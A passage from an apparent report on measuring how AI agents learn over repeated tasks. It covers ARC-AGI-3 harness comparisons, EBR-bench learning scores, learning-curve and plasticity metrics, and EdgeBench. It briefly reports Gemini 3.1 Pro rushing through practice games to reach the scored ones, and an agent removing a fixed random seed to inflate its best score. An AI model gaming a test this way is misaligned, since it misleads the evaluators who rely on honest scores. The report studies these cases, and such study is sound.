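| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | 39.1 | $37,300 | $18,100 |
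| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | 35.9 | $26,100 | $17,300 |

The best score was 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter, but these came from different effort settings. With both at maximum effort, the gap was 35.9 points. Effort made a large difference with the Standard harness and almost none with the Provider Adapter. A likely explanation is that a model that loses its reasoning has to reconstruct it every turn, and does so better when it can think longer. Keeping the reasoning also saved money, because Astra used 49% fewer tokens with the Provider Adapter in the games it solved with both harnesses.

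Small differences in the table may be due to chance. ARC Prize bases each score on a single run, so readers cannot tell whether 99.9% at high effort is really better than 98.6% at maximum. The model also scored twice as high with no reasoning effort as with low effort on the Standard harness, which is hard to explain. The foundation's policy limits the cost of a run to $10,000, but every run in the table cost more. Stopping the runs at the limit might have produced different scores.

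The foundation now reports both harnesses because they measure different things. The Standard harness tests models under the same minimal conditions and leaves each one to decide what to write down, so its scores are more useful for comparing how well models from several companies take notes. Astra took its notes in a compact notation of its own, with entries such as "P=(24,20), empty, facing west" for the player's position and state. The Provider Adapter measures how well a model performs with the memory features its maker designed for it, so the 99.9% score is more useful to a company that plans to use Astra with those features.

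Neither score is a general measure of Astra's ability to learn. The gap between them also isn't the gain described in the previous section, because the Standard harness still lets the model keep notes. The preserved reasoning may contain lessons about the game, but it may also contain an unfinished plan that the model continues. An evaluator can read the notes to see what the model learned, but the foundation can't see the preserved reasoning, so the higher-scoring harness is harder to study.

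With the Provider Adapter at maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96.0% of the levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. The benchmark score can't show how large this advantage is, because scores on each level are capped at 115%, which an agent reaches with only about 7% fewer actions than the baseline. ARC Prize had expected people to keep using fewer actions than AI systems even after the systems could finish the games.

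This is arguably the fairer harness for comparing the system with people, who also remember their plans from one move to the next. But the human testers had no written record to consult, and they cost much less. The foundation estimates that it paid them about $12.78 per game attempted, plus $5 for each game solved, while Astra's 99.9% run cost about $340 per game.

ARC Prize also tried Astra with PRO-LONG, a harness that lets the model run code. In a maze game with guards, the model wrote a program for navigation, added others for combat and moving patrols, and checked their predictions against the game. ARC Prize treats the result as the combined performance of the model and its tools, since the human testers had no similar tools.

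Company announcements can omit these distinctions. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives the 99.9% score in its opening paragraph without naming the harness. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI said its scores were the highest at any effort level. Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy told the magazine that rerunning tests under different conditions can be done quickly and is better for marketing. For this benchmark, choosing the best effort level adds at most 3.2 points with the Provider Adapter, so the unnamed harness matters far more. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports that the newer GPT-6.2 Astra reached 100%, again with a provider adapter.

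### Ten rounds of a board game

Most people finish with an ARC-AGI-3 game in under ten minutes. EBR-bench, from the research group Epoch AI, tests learning over a much longer period. The agent repeatedly plays *Earthborne Rangers*, a card-based board game about exploring a wilderness. One playthrough covers the first five days of the game's story and takes an experienced person two to four hours. The score is how many of 21 objectives the agent completes. The objectives include missions, rewards and notable events, and the agent has to discover them for itself.

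Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (2026) reported the first results on July 1. Epoch AI chose the game because it is obscure enough that models probably haven't memorised it and people can take dozens of playthroughs to master it. Each agent received the rules, a card database and a map, was encouraged to take notes, and was told that only the last 20% of its playthroughs would count. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro showed no visible improvement, even over 30 playthroughs, and stayed far below an experienced human player's score of 20.

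The researchers examined how the agents played to find the cause. Damage in this game, called "fatigue", removes cards from the player's deck, and the day ends when the deck is empty. An expert takes about 0.6 points of fatigue per round and gets about 15 rounds a day. A random player takes 3.5 points and gets about five rounds. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 took 2.1 points and got fewer than eight, so they had much less time than an expert to complete objectives.

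The agents also explored too little. A player builds a deck before each playthrough, and the strongest deck may allow twice the score of the weakest. There are 32 broad types of deck, but each model used one type for at least half of its practice playthroughs, and some never tried another. The older models GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.1 had tried four to five times as many decks as Opus 4.8. In practice playthroughs 21 to 24, Gemini 3.1 Pro sometimes ended the game as quickly as it could to reach the playthroughs that counted.

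To see whether better knowledge would help, the researchers gave the agents a strategy guide written by an experienced player. The agents then completed between 2 and 3.5 more objectives. This makes the flat scores more informative, because it shows that the agents had room to improve and could use at least some good advice that they hadn't worked out for themselves. Epoch AI later wrote a more detailed guide, which had a larger effect.

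### The learning score

Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)* describes how the test has changed since then. An agent now has ten playthroughs, of which eight are for learning and two count towards the score. The *topline score* is the better of the last two. To find out how much the practice helped, Epoch also ran separate agents that had only two playthroughs and knew that they had to score as high as possible immediately. The learning score is

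L = S₁₀ − S₂,

where S₁₀ is the better of the last two scores in a ten-playthrough run and S₂ is the better score in a two-playthrough run. Suppose an agent scores 9 and 11 at the end of a long run, and a fresh agent with the same model scores 5 and 7. The learning score is 11 − 7 = 4 objectives. It is important to take the better of two scores on both sides. If Epoch compared the better score after practice with an average score before it, even an agent that learned nothing would usually appear to improve.

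Unlike the agent in the previous section's no-memory control, the agent with two playthroughs keeps its notes, so a lesson from its first playthrough can help in its second. If a model learns everything important in one playthrough, both S₂ and S₁₀ may be high and the learning score close to zero. The score therefore measures the value of eight additional playthroughs and can miss learning that happens very quickly.

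At the end of July, learning scores were close to zero or negative. By October, Claude Opus 5.5 completed five more objectives after ten playthroughs than after two, and other leading models gained between two and three. Epoch AI attributes the change to better note-taking by more capable models. The test also got new compaction settings and a clearer prompt in the meantime, which could have contributed. The new learning score can't explain the increase, because Epoch had already used it for the July results. Retesting GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 with the latest settings would show how much of the increase comes from the models.

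The gain of five objectives comes from one experimental setting, which Epoch doesn't identify, so it may be higher than Opus 5.5's gain in the default test. It is still large on a scale of 21. Within about three months, a reader who relied on the July report's title would have had an outdated view of what AI systems could do.

### The effect of compaction

In August, Epoch ran five models with two compaction thresholds, 250,000 tokens and about 90% of each model's context window (usually between 880,000 and 950,000 tokens). The table shows how using the lower threshold changed the topline score. One objective is worth about 4.8 percentage points.

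| Model | Change in score (percentage points) | Change in objectives |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | +13.3 | +2.8 |
| Claude Opus 5 | +4.3 | +0.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | +3.4 | +0.7 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | +0.4 | +0.1 |
| Claude Fable 5 | −11.9 | −2.5 |

The choice of threshold affected GPT-5.5 and Fable 5 about as much as eight additional playthroughs affected most leading models in October. Moving both from the higher threshold to the lower one also shifts the comparison between them by 5.3 objectives in favour of GPT-5.5. An evaluator who used a single threshold to be fair would therefore have given one of them a considerable advantage.

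Epoch first dealt with this by running every model with both thresholds and reporting the better score. This reduces the risk of under-elicitation but favours lucky results, because the higher of two noisy averages tends to be above the true one even if the threshold makes no difference. Since September, Epoch has run models with only the lower threshold, except for the Claude Fable series, which it runs at 90% because only those models had benefited significantly. The leaderboard keeps the better of the two results for older runs, so it mixes the two methods.

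### Comparing people with AI systems

Between July 15 and August 15, 2026, Epoch AI had people play the same version of the game. It recruited 15 participants from the personal and professional networks of the benchmark's creators, and 13 stayed in the study. They used a text interface with the same information the agents had. Epoch AI paid them $30 an hour for up to 60 hours, with a bonus of 25% for a score of at least 10 and 50% for at least 15. Participants could stop before the tenth playthrough if they announced in advance that the next two would count. The best score by any person so far is 21 out of 21.

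Epoch had to calculate the learning score differently for people because it can't make a person forget the game, whereas it can start a new copy of an agent that has never played. For each participant, it subtracted the better of the first two scores from the better of the two that counted. The participants knew that their first two playthroughs wouldn't count, while the agents with only two playthroughs knew that theirs would.

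This difference could make people look like better learners, since they had less reason to score well at the start. Epoch thinks the effect is limited, because the game is hard for beginners and the records showed participants trying hard from the beginning. Epoch could also put both groups on the same scale, without any new games, by calculating the human version of the score from the first two playthroughs of each agent's ten-playthrough run.

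The participants also differed in experience, and some already knew *Earthborne Rangers*. Someone who starts with a high score has less left to learn. We therefore can't infer much from this group's average learning score about how quickly a typical beginner would improve.

### An outside audit

Epoch hired Generality Labs, a company that audits benchmarks, to review the original version of EBR-bench in July. The auditors praised the game and its construction, and found a software bug that Epoch fixed in August. They were more critical of the benchmark as a test of learning, saying that it "may measure continual learning" but that its setup did not bring out the models' full abilities.

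The auditors noted that an agent could carry lessons forward only in its notes and compaction summaries, and suggested running the test without one or both. Epoch AI considered this impractical because models compact several times within a single playthrough. It pointed to its two-playthrough comparison, but that changes the amount of practice without isolating the effect of memory. A simpler control would delete the notes and summaries between playthroughs but allow them within each one.

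The auditors also found that agents filled their notes with irrelevant anecdotes and left contradictions in them. They proposed that Epoch force the agents to reorganise their notes regularly, warn them before each compaction, and schedule compaction between stages of the game. Epoch declined all three proposals because it considers managing notes and coping with compaction part of the ability it wants to measure.

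Another suggestion was to use the same compaction method for every model. Epoch found this compelling but kept each company's own method, since customers would probably use it. ARC Prize began with the opposite policy. Both policies are reasonable, but Epoch's choice means a difference between two models on EBR-bench may come from their companies' compaction software.

Epoch tried giving agents more practice, as the auditors recommended, but stopped the 18-playthrough runs in September because they cost a lot and had little effect. This could hide learning in newer models. Longer practice helps little if an agent takes poor notes, but an agent that gains five objectives in ten playthroughs might gain more in 18. Running the longer test occasionally, on the best learner available, would keep the cost down. Epoch accepts that the benchmark probably doesn't measure the upper limit of what models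 can learn.

### The banned card

GPT-6 Astra got a perfect score on more than half its attempts, according to *Benjamin Ou*, Epoch AI's page for one of the benchmark's researchers. It did so by exploiting one very powerful card, which let it avoid much of the fatigue and travel that normally make the game difficult. Earlier models had used the card, but not to its full potential. In September, Epoch removed the card from the game and all the reference materials.

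There is a good case against the ban. The card was part of the game, Astra broke no rules by using it, and the best human participant used it too. Epoch changed the rules only after seeing the result. Finding a strategy that others have missed is an important part of learning, and a company would usually be pleased if an employee found a much quicker way to do a job. If evaluators remove every strategy that works too well, they will penalise the systems that are best at finding such strategies.

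Epoch AI agrees that the approach was legitimate, but wants to measure a wider range of skills than finding "one weird trick". With the card, an agent can succeed without learning to manage fatigue or plan efficient routes. Once several models have perfect scores, the test also can't show which of them learned more. The ban therefore makes sense if the aim is to measure general skill at the game. Without it, the test better measures whether an agent can find the strongest strategy available.

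A perfect score doesn't show whether Astra recognised the card's value from its description before playing or discovered the trick after several attempts. The learning score could help distinguish the two. If agents with only two playthroughs also scored close to 21, practice contributed little. If they scored much lower, Astra probably needed experience to find the trick or use it well.

Epoch plans to test new models with and without the card, but to put only the scores without it on the leaderboard. It reran GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5 under the new rule, and found that the ban made no significant difference to the scores of several leading models other than Astra. The comparison with people is less even, because the top human score on the chart comes from a participant who could use the card, while new models have to play without it. Asking a few participants to play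 again under the new rule would help, though they would now be more experienced.

### What a null result can claim

A null result is harder to interpret than a positive one, because a single setting in which the system clearly learns is enough to show that it can, while a null result covers only the settings that the evaluator tried. The July report on EBR-bench supports only the claim that three named models, with a simple harness and their own notes, didn't visibly improve over 10 or 30 playthroughs of this game. Epoch AI warned that a better setup might produce stronger results. It had tried code execution, Claude Code and Codex without any significant improvement, which makes the null result more convincing but doesn't rule out that another setup would work.

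The evaluator should also state how large an improvement the test could have missed. Suppose topline scores vary from run to run with a standard deviation of two objectives, and there are five runs with practice and five without. The standard error of the difference is √(4/5 + 4/5), or about 1.3 objectives, and the 95% confidence interval extends almost three objectives in each direction. A measured learning score of zero would therefore not rule out a real gain of two objectives, which is about what several models achieved in October. With ten runs of each kind, the interval would shrink to about two objectives either way. Epoch's July report used only one to three runs per model.

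Supplying the missing knowledge, as Epoch did with its strategy guide, is a useful check on any null result. If the guide raises the score, the system can use the knowledge but failed to discover or keep it. If a good guide doesn't help, the system may be unable to carry out the strategy, or the harness may prevent it from doing so, and more practice probably wouldn't help.

The template below lists what a report on learning should include, with two of this section's tests as examples. The report should also give the total cost, and the same details for every setting that the evaluator tried but left out of the headline result.

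| What to report | GPT-6 Astra's 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 | EBR-bench, default since September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Test version | Semi-private games, median human baseline | Version 4, one card banned |
| Reasoning effort | Maximum | State for each model |
| What persists | Notes the model chooses to keep during a game | Notes and compaction summaries across playthroughs |
| Compaction | None | At 250,000 tokens; Claude Fable models at 90% of their limit |
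| Tools | None | Card lookup, map, route finder, rulebook, notes folder |
| Subagents | None | None; up to four in a separate test |
| Practice | None before the game | Eight playthroughs |
| Attempts that count | One run, all actions | Better of the last two playthroughs |
| What the system knows about scoring | It should win; nothing about efficiency | Only the last two playthroughs count; it must discover the objectives |
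| Control for learning | None | Separate run with two playthroughs |
| Number of runs | One | Five |

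## Measuring how fast a system learns

Suppose two agents have the same learning score on EBR-bench, but one stops improving after its fourth playthrough and the other only starts improving in its eighth. To tell them apart, an evaluator needs a *learning curve*, which plots performance against experience. Evaluators can count experience in tasks, actions, hours, tokens or dollars, and their choice can change which system looks like the faster learner.

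### Reading a learning curve

The usual ways of comparing learning curves predate language-model agents. *Transfer Learning for Reinforcement Learning Domains* (Taylor and Stone, 2009), a survey of research on programs that learn from rewards, describes five measures for judging whether practice on one task helps a program learn another.

An invented example shows how the measures can give conflicting results. Two copies of a firm's assistant start work for a new client. One has notes from 40 invoices it processed for an earlier client, and the other has none. The firm tests frozen copies of both after every ten invoices.

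| New client's invoices processed | 0 | 10 | 20 | 30 | 40 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score with earlier notes | 60 | 66 | 70 | 72 | 73 | 73 |
| Score without notes | 40 | 55 | 68 | 74 | 77 | 78 |

The *initial advantage*, which Taylor and Stone call the jumpstart, is 60 − 40 = 20 points. It measures the value of the old notes before any practice with the new client, so it doesn't measure how fast either copy learns afterwards. The copy without notes has the higher *final level*, 78 to 73. But evaluators often can't tell whether a system has stopped improving, and two systems can reach the same level after very different amounts of practice.

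The *time to a threshold* depends on which threshold the evaluator picks. The copy with notes reaches a score of 70 after 20 invoices, and the copy without notes reaches it after 30. If the firm requires 75, the copy without notes gets there after 40 invoices and the copy with notes never does.

The other two measures use the *area under the curve*, which rewards a system for doing well throughout. Joining the points with straight lines gives an area of 3,475 with notes and 3,330 without. Taylor and Stone's transfer ratio is

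r = (area with transfer − area without) / area without,

which is 4.4% here. If both copies stayed at their final levels for another 50 invoices, the ratio would fall to −1.5%, because the copy without notes would have longer to benefit from its higher level. The ratio also depends on where the scale starts. Subtracting 30 points from every score would raise it from 4.4% to 7.9%, although neither copy would have done anything differently.

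The evaluator must also decide whether to count the 40 invoices from the earlier client. If they count, the copy with notes needed 60 invoices to reach 70, twice as many as the copy without. *Curriculum Learning for Reinforcement Learning Domains* (2020) calls a comparison that includes earlier practice "strong transfer" and one that ignores it "weak transfer". Ignoring it is reasonable if the firm had to process those invoices anyway, but not if it paid for them as training. Taylor and Stone found that most of the methods they surveyed ignored earlier practice, and they recommend reporting several measures together because none is sufficient alone.

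Each unit of experience has drawbacks. Counting tasks treats a short invoice and a long audit alike. Counting actions, as ARC-AGI-3 does, leaves out the thinking between them. Counting tokens includes the thinking, but a token from a large model usually takes more computing than one from a small model. Cost in dollars partly reflects this difference, but it also depends on the vendor's prices.

### Counting tokens on repeated tasks

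In SEA-Eval, Jiang and colleagues use tokens as their main evidence of learning. An agent that remembers how it completed a task shouldn't have to work out the method again, so its token use should fall with repetition even if it succeeds every time. Each agent does the same task three times and then does two variants, which might use a different website or file name. The table below gives average token use, in thousands, for the 12 easy tasks.

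| Agent | First | Second | Third | Variant 1 | Variant 2 | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GenericAgent | 199 | 79 | 64 | 96 | 140 | 95.0% |
| Claude Code | 252 | 94 | 100 | 172 | 105 | 91.7% |
| Codex | 129 | 116 | 115 | 107 | 158 | 85.0% |
| Hermes | 356 | 271 | 227 | 234 | 299 | 65.0% |
| OpenClaw | 1,905 | 1,059 | 1,119 | 869 | 898 | 96.7% |

GenericAgent and OpenClaw succeeded almost equally often, but by the third attempt OpenClaw used more than 17 times as many tokens. GenericAgent reduced its token use by 68% over the three attempts, Claude Code by 60% and Codex by only 10%. Codex may have had less to learn, because it used the fewest tokens on the first attempt. Codex ran on GPT-5.5, while the other agents used Claude Opus 4.6, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of the software.

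Jiang and colleagues describe OpenClaw's learning as "pseudo-evolution" because the median change in its token use per task was close to zero. But its average token use fell by 41% between the first and third attempts, so OpenClaw probably saved a lot of tokens on a few tasks and little on the rest, rather than learning nothing.

Token use can also fall without any useful learning. Vendors cache repeated text to avoid processing it again, and Jiang and colleagues think this partly explains the low token counts for Claude Code and Codex. They also stopped those two agents and Hermes after 15 minutes, which limited how many tokens a long attempt could use. An agent that gives up sooner also uses fewer tokens, so evaluators should report the success rate for each attempt as well as for the whole sequence.

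An agent may also save tokens by memorising the answer. Jiang and colleagues saw OpenClaw do this on repeated tasks. When OpenClaw did a variant of a task after three unrelated tasks, its median token use was 22% higher than on the original task, while GenericAgent's was 29% lower.

### Twenty rounds of board games

Singh and colleagues (October 2026) measure *agent plasticity*, which is how much better an agent plays for each dollar it spends on learning. The model's weights never change, and every game starts with a fresh context. The agent keeps only a folder of Python programs, strategies and notes that it wrote after earlier games.

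In the main chess test, the agent plays 16 training games per round against a weakened version of the chess program Stockfish. A much stronger version then grades each of the agent's moves. The agent's model reviews the games and grades and revises the folder. If the new files have the wrong format or a program doesn't load, the model can try again, up to six times in all. Failed attempts count towards the cost.

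At each checkpoint, the agent also plays 12 held-out games against opponents about as strong as those in training, and 12 against a stronger opponent. It never sees these games or their results when it revises the folder. A win earns one point and a draw half a point, and the score is the percentage of available points. An unfinished game counts as a loss.

The agents go through 20 rounds of this. Singh and colleagues tested eight models in chess, which also had an easier version. They tested some of the models in Go on a 5×5 board and in Hex, where players try to connect opposite sides of the board, on a 6×6 board. The table shows some of the held-out results. The final chess scores are averages over the last five checkpoints.

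| Game | Model | Start | End |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess, hard version | Claude Fable 5 | 37.5% | 73.3% |
| Chess, hard version | Claude Opus 5 | 25.0% | 66.4% |
| Chess, hard version | GPT-5.6 Sol | about 0% | 36.9% |
| Go | Claude Fable 5 | 20% | 80% |
| Go | Claude Opus 4.8 | 40% | 10–25% |
| Hex | GPT-5.6 Sol | 40% | 77.5% |

Gains against the stronger opponents were generally smaller or less consistent, although Fable 5 improved from 0% to 50% in Go and Sol from 28.1% to 78.1% in Hex. Opus 4.8 got worse in Go but improved substantially in Hex, and it rose from 0% to 19% in the easier chess games. Several other models stayed near their starting scores in chess despite having the same number of rounds and the same kind of feedback.

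The saved files show what some of the agents learned. At first, GPT-5.6 Sol chose every chess move itself. After its first review, it wrote a chess engine, a program that looks several moves ahead, and in a game at checkpoint 18 the engine chose every move. Fable 5 also wrote an engine and fixed it after specific mistakes. When one game reached the move limit and scored zero, Fable changed the engine to value a draw more highly as the limit approached. GPT-5.6 Luna kept running out of its 64 model calls per game, and eventually wrote itself a note to play the first legal move on the list. In one game, following this note lost it a knight and then allowed checkmate.

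Given the time, a model might have been able to write a chess engine before its first game. Singh and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate the value of experience from the value of the extra computing spent on reviewing it. They suggest a control that gets the same budget for revising its files but no feedback from games. They do have direct evidence of one small lesson learned from a game. After a loss, Sol added a bad opening move to a list of moves for its engine to avoid, and the engine played a better move when the position came up again. When the entry was removed, the engine went back to the bad move. The entry helps only in that exact position.

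Some agents hardly used what they had saved. Luna ignored its files in about 98% of the chess decisions where they were relevant, and Gemini 3.1 Pro in about 87%. For Fable 5, Opus 5, Opus 4.8 and Sol, the figure was between 2% and 6%. Opus 4.8 used its files about as consistently as Fable 5 but improved much less, so using the files wasn't enough for large gains. In Go, Opus 4.8's share of decisions with successful reuse rose to 93% while its score fell. Gemini 3.1 Pro assigned the labels behind these figures, based on the games and execution logs.

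The last test used NetHack, a dungeon game where the player sees only part of the world. Six models played ten new games per checkpoint for 40 rounds, using Claude Code or Codex.

| Model | Average score, checkpoints 0–2 | Average score, checkpoints 36–40 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | about 2,000 | about 6,000 |
| Claude Opus 5 | about 1,500 | about 1,900 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | about 680 | about 800 |
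| Claude Opus 4.8 | about 700 | about 730 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | about 570 | about 420 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | about 210 | about 120 |

Sol was one of the fastest learners in the board games but got worse at NetHack. An evaluator who tested only one kind of game could have misjudged how well it learns in general.

### Points per thousand dollars

The simplest measure of efficiency divides the improvement on held-out games by the total cost of learning, which includes playing the training games and revising the files. This works poorly once the agent stops improving, because further practice adds to the cost but not to the score. Singh and colleagues therefore fit a curve to the scores and measure efficiency up to the point where most of the improvement has happened. The curve is

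S(C) = S₀ + A · Cʰ / (Cʰ + C₅₀ʰ),

where C is the amount spent on learning so far, S₀ is the starting score and A is the total rise. C₅₀ is the cost of reaching half the rise, and h controls how sharply the score climbs around that point. With no spending, the fraction is 0 and the score is S₀. At C = C₅₀ the fraction is exactly one half, and with very large spending it approaches 1.

Singh and colleagues then find C*, the cost at the first checkpoint where the fitted curve has completed at least 90% of its rise. Plasticity is the fitted gain up to that point divided by the cost:

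P = (S(C*) − S₀) / C*.

As an example, suppose two systems both have h = 2. The fraction equals 0.9 when C² is nine times C₅₀², so each system reaches 90% of its rise at three times its C₅₀. Suppose each also has a checkpoint at exactly that value of C.

| | System P | System Q |
|---|---|---|
| Starting score, S₀ | 20 | 50 |
| Total rise, A | 50 | 30 |
| Cost of half the rise, C₅₀ | $100 | $200 |
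| Cost of 90% of the rise, C* | $300 | $600 |
| Gain at C* | 45 | 27 |
| Plasticity, points per $1,000 | 150 | 45 |
| Score at C* | 65 | 77 |
| Level the curve approaches | 70 | 80 |

System P gains more than three times as much per dollar as System Q, but Q scores higher at every level of spending. After $100 of learning, for example, Q scores 56 and P scores 45. Q is therefore the better choice for a firm that wants the best performance, whatever its budget. P's higher plasticity would matter more if the firm expected to use the system on new kinds of work where Q had no head start.

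Stopping at 90% makes a large difference. If P continued to practise until it had spent $1,000, it would score only about 50 points per $1,000 on the simple measure. The timing of the checkpoints also matters. If P's first checkpoint after the 90% point came at $400 instead of $300, its plasticity would be 118, even with the same learning curve.

The real results also rank the systems differently by plasticity than by final level. On the average curve for chess, Go and Hex, GPT-5.6 Sol has the highest plasticity, at 298 points per $1,000. Opus 5 comes second with 233, while the figures for Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 are only 57 and 14. But Fable 5 has the highest final level. The two measures agree on Sol and Opus 4.8, since Sol has higher plasticity and finished above Opus 4.8 after starting below it.

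GPT-5.6 Luna has a plasticity of 0 because Singh and colleagues give that value to any system whose curve has risen by less than 10 points when it reaches 90%. They give no value for GPT-5.5, which was still improving slowly when its runs ended.

In NetHack, Opus 5.5's fitted score rose by 66.25 points at a cost of about $1,073, which gives a plasticity of 61.75. This figure isn't comparable with Fable's 57 in the board games because Singh and colleagues converted NetHack's raw scores to a different scale, on which 213.6 becomes 0 and about 6,527 becomes 100. They found no reliable rise in the other five models' scores.

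### Noise, regressions and prices

With only 12 games per checkpoint, one win changes the chess score by 8.3 points. If we treat each game as an independent win or loss, Fable's starting score of 37.5% has a standard error of √(0.375 × 0.625 / 12), or about 14 points. Its later average covers 60 games and has a standard error of about 6 points. The 95% confidence interval for its measured gain of 36 points is therefore about ±30 points. Fable almost certainly improved, but we can't tell whether it improved less than Opus 5, whose measured gain was 41 points. Fitting a curve to all the checkpoints reduces this uncertainty because the result depends less on the first 12 games.

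NetHack scores are noisier still. Opus 5.5's average jumped to 9,015 at checkpoint 10, but three of the ten games supplied 69% of the points. Between checkpoints 10 and 40, its average varied from 3,518 to 16,689. Every model played the same ten games at a given checkpoint, but the games changed from one checkpoint to the next, so a higher score may partly reflect easier games. Each model also had only one run of 40 rounds, and a second run might have produced different early notes and a different curve.

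Singh and colleagues' fitted curve can only rise, so it can hide losses. In Go, Opus 5 improved substantially until an error in one of its own tools made its score drop sharply at the last checkpoint. The fit treats that drop as noise, but a customer who installed the latest version would have got the broken tool. The 90% measure also can't distinguish a decline from no change. In NetHack, it counts both Sol's decline and Opus 4.8's nearly flat scores as no reliable rise. The simple measure can be negative, so it would at least show Sol's decline. Singh and colleagues recommend publishing the full curves. Evaluators could also report the largest fall from an earlier peak.

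Plasticity per dollar changes whenever prices change. If a vendor halves its price, the plasticity of an agent that uses its model doubles, even though the agent learns exactly as before. An 80% price cut for Fable would raise its figure from 57 to 285, almost the same as Sol's. Buyers need to know current prices, but researchers who want to compare learning over time should also publish token counts. Singh and colleagues provide curves in both dollars and tokens.

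### Twelve hours on one task

*EdgeBench* (Zhu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), published in July by researchers at ByteDance, measures how agents learn over hours of work on a task. It has 134 tasks in science, software, optimisation, professional work, formal mathematics and games, and an agent can work on each for at least 12 hours. On the tasks for which the researchers recorded human effort, experts needed an average of 57.2 hours. The agent can test its work as often as it likes and submit versions to a hidden judge for feedback. The benchmark also scores the agent's work at regular intervals without showing it the results.

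Five models worked on every task three times. Claude Opus 4.8 had the highest average score, which rose from 39.0 after two hours to 51.3 after twelve, while the lowest-scoring model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, rose from 23.3 to 31.0. Zhu and colleagues found that the average curves closely follow the formula

S(t) = S_max / (1 + (t_mid / t)^β),

where t is the time spent, S_max is the level the curve approaches, t_mid is the time needed to reach half of it, and β controls the steepness. They call this a log-sigmoid because it makes an S-shape when time is on a logarithmic scale. It is the same curve that Singh and colleagues use, with a starting score of zero and hours in place of dollars.

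The fit has an average R² of 0.998, meaning that the formula accounts for 99.8% of the variation in the average scores over time. A high R² is to be expected here, because each score is the best so far and can never fall, and a formula with three adjustable numbers will usually fit a smooth rising average well. Three other S-shaped formulas fit almost equally well, with typical errors of 0.398 to 0.404 points compared with 0.390 for the log-sigmoid. In a harder test, the log-sigmoid was fitted to only the first 6.5 hours of each 12-hour average and predicted the rest with a typical error below one point.

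Best-so-far scores can also rise through luck. During development, an agent playing NetHack removed a fixed random seed to make its results vary more. Over 311 submissions, its best score was 1,501 and its average was 484. The researchers revised or excluded tasks that agents could exploit in such ways.

To control for luck, they also compared two ways of running Opus 4.8 on 17 tasks. It either worked continuously for 12 hours or made six separate two-hour attempts, with everything deleted between attempts and only the best result counted. The continuous runs averaged 43.0 and the separate attempts 36.1. The 6.9-point difference is good evidence that keeping earlier work and feedback helped. It probably understates the total value of learning, because the agent could also learn within each two-hour attempt.

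To compare generations of models, Zhu and colleagues chose 18 tasks on which the models' first attempts scored about the same, and measured how much each model improved in two hours. The gain was about eight times as large for GPT-5.5 (April 2026) as for GPT-5-Codex (September 2025). A line through the two leading models at each release date gives a doubling time of about three months. A larger share of the newer models' submissions improved on the previous best, though newer models didn't consistently submit more often.

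Matching the first attempts removes most of the initial advantage from this comparison. But a newer model may also have more of the knowledge that becomes useful only later in the task, and a model that generates text faster can try more in two hours. The trend also can't continue indefinitely on these tasks, because the maximum score is 100.

EdgeBench measures improvement within one long task. An agent that spends 12 hours on a piece of software builds up working code, test results and a list of failed ideas, all of which help it finish that software. The benchmark doesn't test whether they would help with the next project. In Singh and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, each game starts from the opening position, and the agent benefits only from lessons that apply to other games. So a firm that wants an assistant to improve from one client to the next can't assume that this ability also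 doubles every three months.

### Smooth averages of sudden jumps

A smooth average curve doesn't mean that any individual system learns smoothly. If ten agents each score 20 on a task until they discover a rule and 90 from then on, but they discover it at different times, their average score rises gradually.

| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agents that know the rule | 0 | 1 | 3 | 7 | 9 | 10 |
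| Average score | 20 | 27 | 41 | 69 | 83 | 90 |

The average follows an S-shaped curve, but no agent ever scores 41 or 69, because each agent has either learned the rule completely or not at all. Someone who saw only the average might wrongly conclude that a typical agent is about halfway through learning by the third or fourth round.

Psychologists have long known that averaging can hide how individuals learn. *Slow or sudden*, a review of research on animal learning, traces this concern to the 1930s, when Krechevsky insisted on studying individual animals. In 1956 William Estes warned that, as *One Giant Leap for Categorizers* puts it, an average curve could come from "an infinite variety of individual curves". Averaging can change the shape of smooth curves too. According to *Power laws of learning and forgetting*, averaging exponential curves, which improve at a constant relative rate,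 tends to produce a power function, whose relative rate of improvement slows over time. *How averaging individual curves transforms their shape* (2023) extends the mathematics to other kinds of curve.

In human data, the average learning curve can differ greatly from individual ones. The Psychonomic Society's *Power Steps to Perfection* describes a study in which people practised four tasks. The average scores closely followed a smooth power law, but a smooth curve best described only 14% to 22% of the participants, depending on the task, while the others improved in steps.

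Zhu and colleagues found similar variety in EdgeBench. Some agents improved steadily on a task, while others plateaued for hours before a sudden breakthrough. ByteDance Seed's *EdgeBench* (2026), the company's summary of the research, describes individual runs as potentially "noisy and volatile", although each model's average curve combines 402 runs. In one run, GPT-5.5 tried to reconstruct a published analysis of gravitational waves and raised its score from 42.8 to 67.0. Only 27 of its 224 submissions improved the best score by at least 0.1 points, and the largest jump came after it identified one part of the analysis as the main obstacle.

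The researchers are clear that their formula describes averages over many tasks. The fit gets steadily worse as they average over fewer tasks, and is worst for single ones. They explain the average with a theory in which each solved part of a task helps the agent solve others. If x is the share of the available points that the agent has earned, progress is proportional to x(1 − x). It is slow at first because the agent has little to build on, and slow at the end because little remains. With time on a logarithmic scale, this gives

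dx / d(ln t) = βx(1 − x),

and solving the equation produces the log-sigmoid. To get one such curve for the whole benchmark, the theory also assumes that most tasks have similar midpoints and speeds.

A much simpler process can produce exactly the same average. Suppose an agent jumps once on each task, from zero to its final score, and its work on a task never helps with the rest of that task or with any other task. If the logarithms of the jump times follow a logistic distribution, which is bell-shaped, the share of tasks completed by time t is 1 / (1 + (t_mid / t)^β). The close fit therefore can't confirm that agents build on earlier successes. The control with separate two-hour attempts is better evidence for that.

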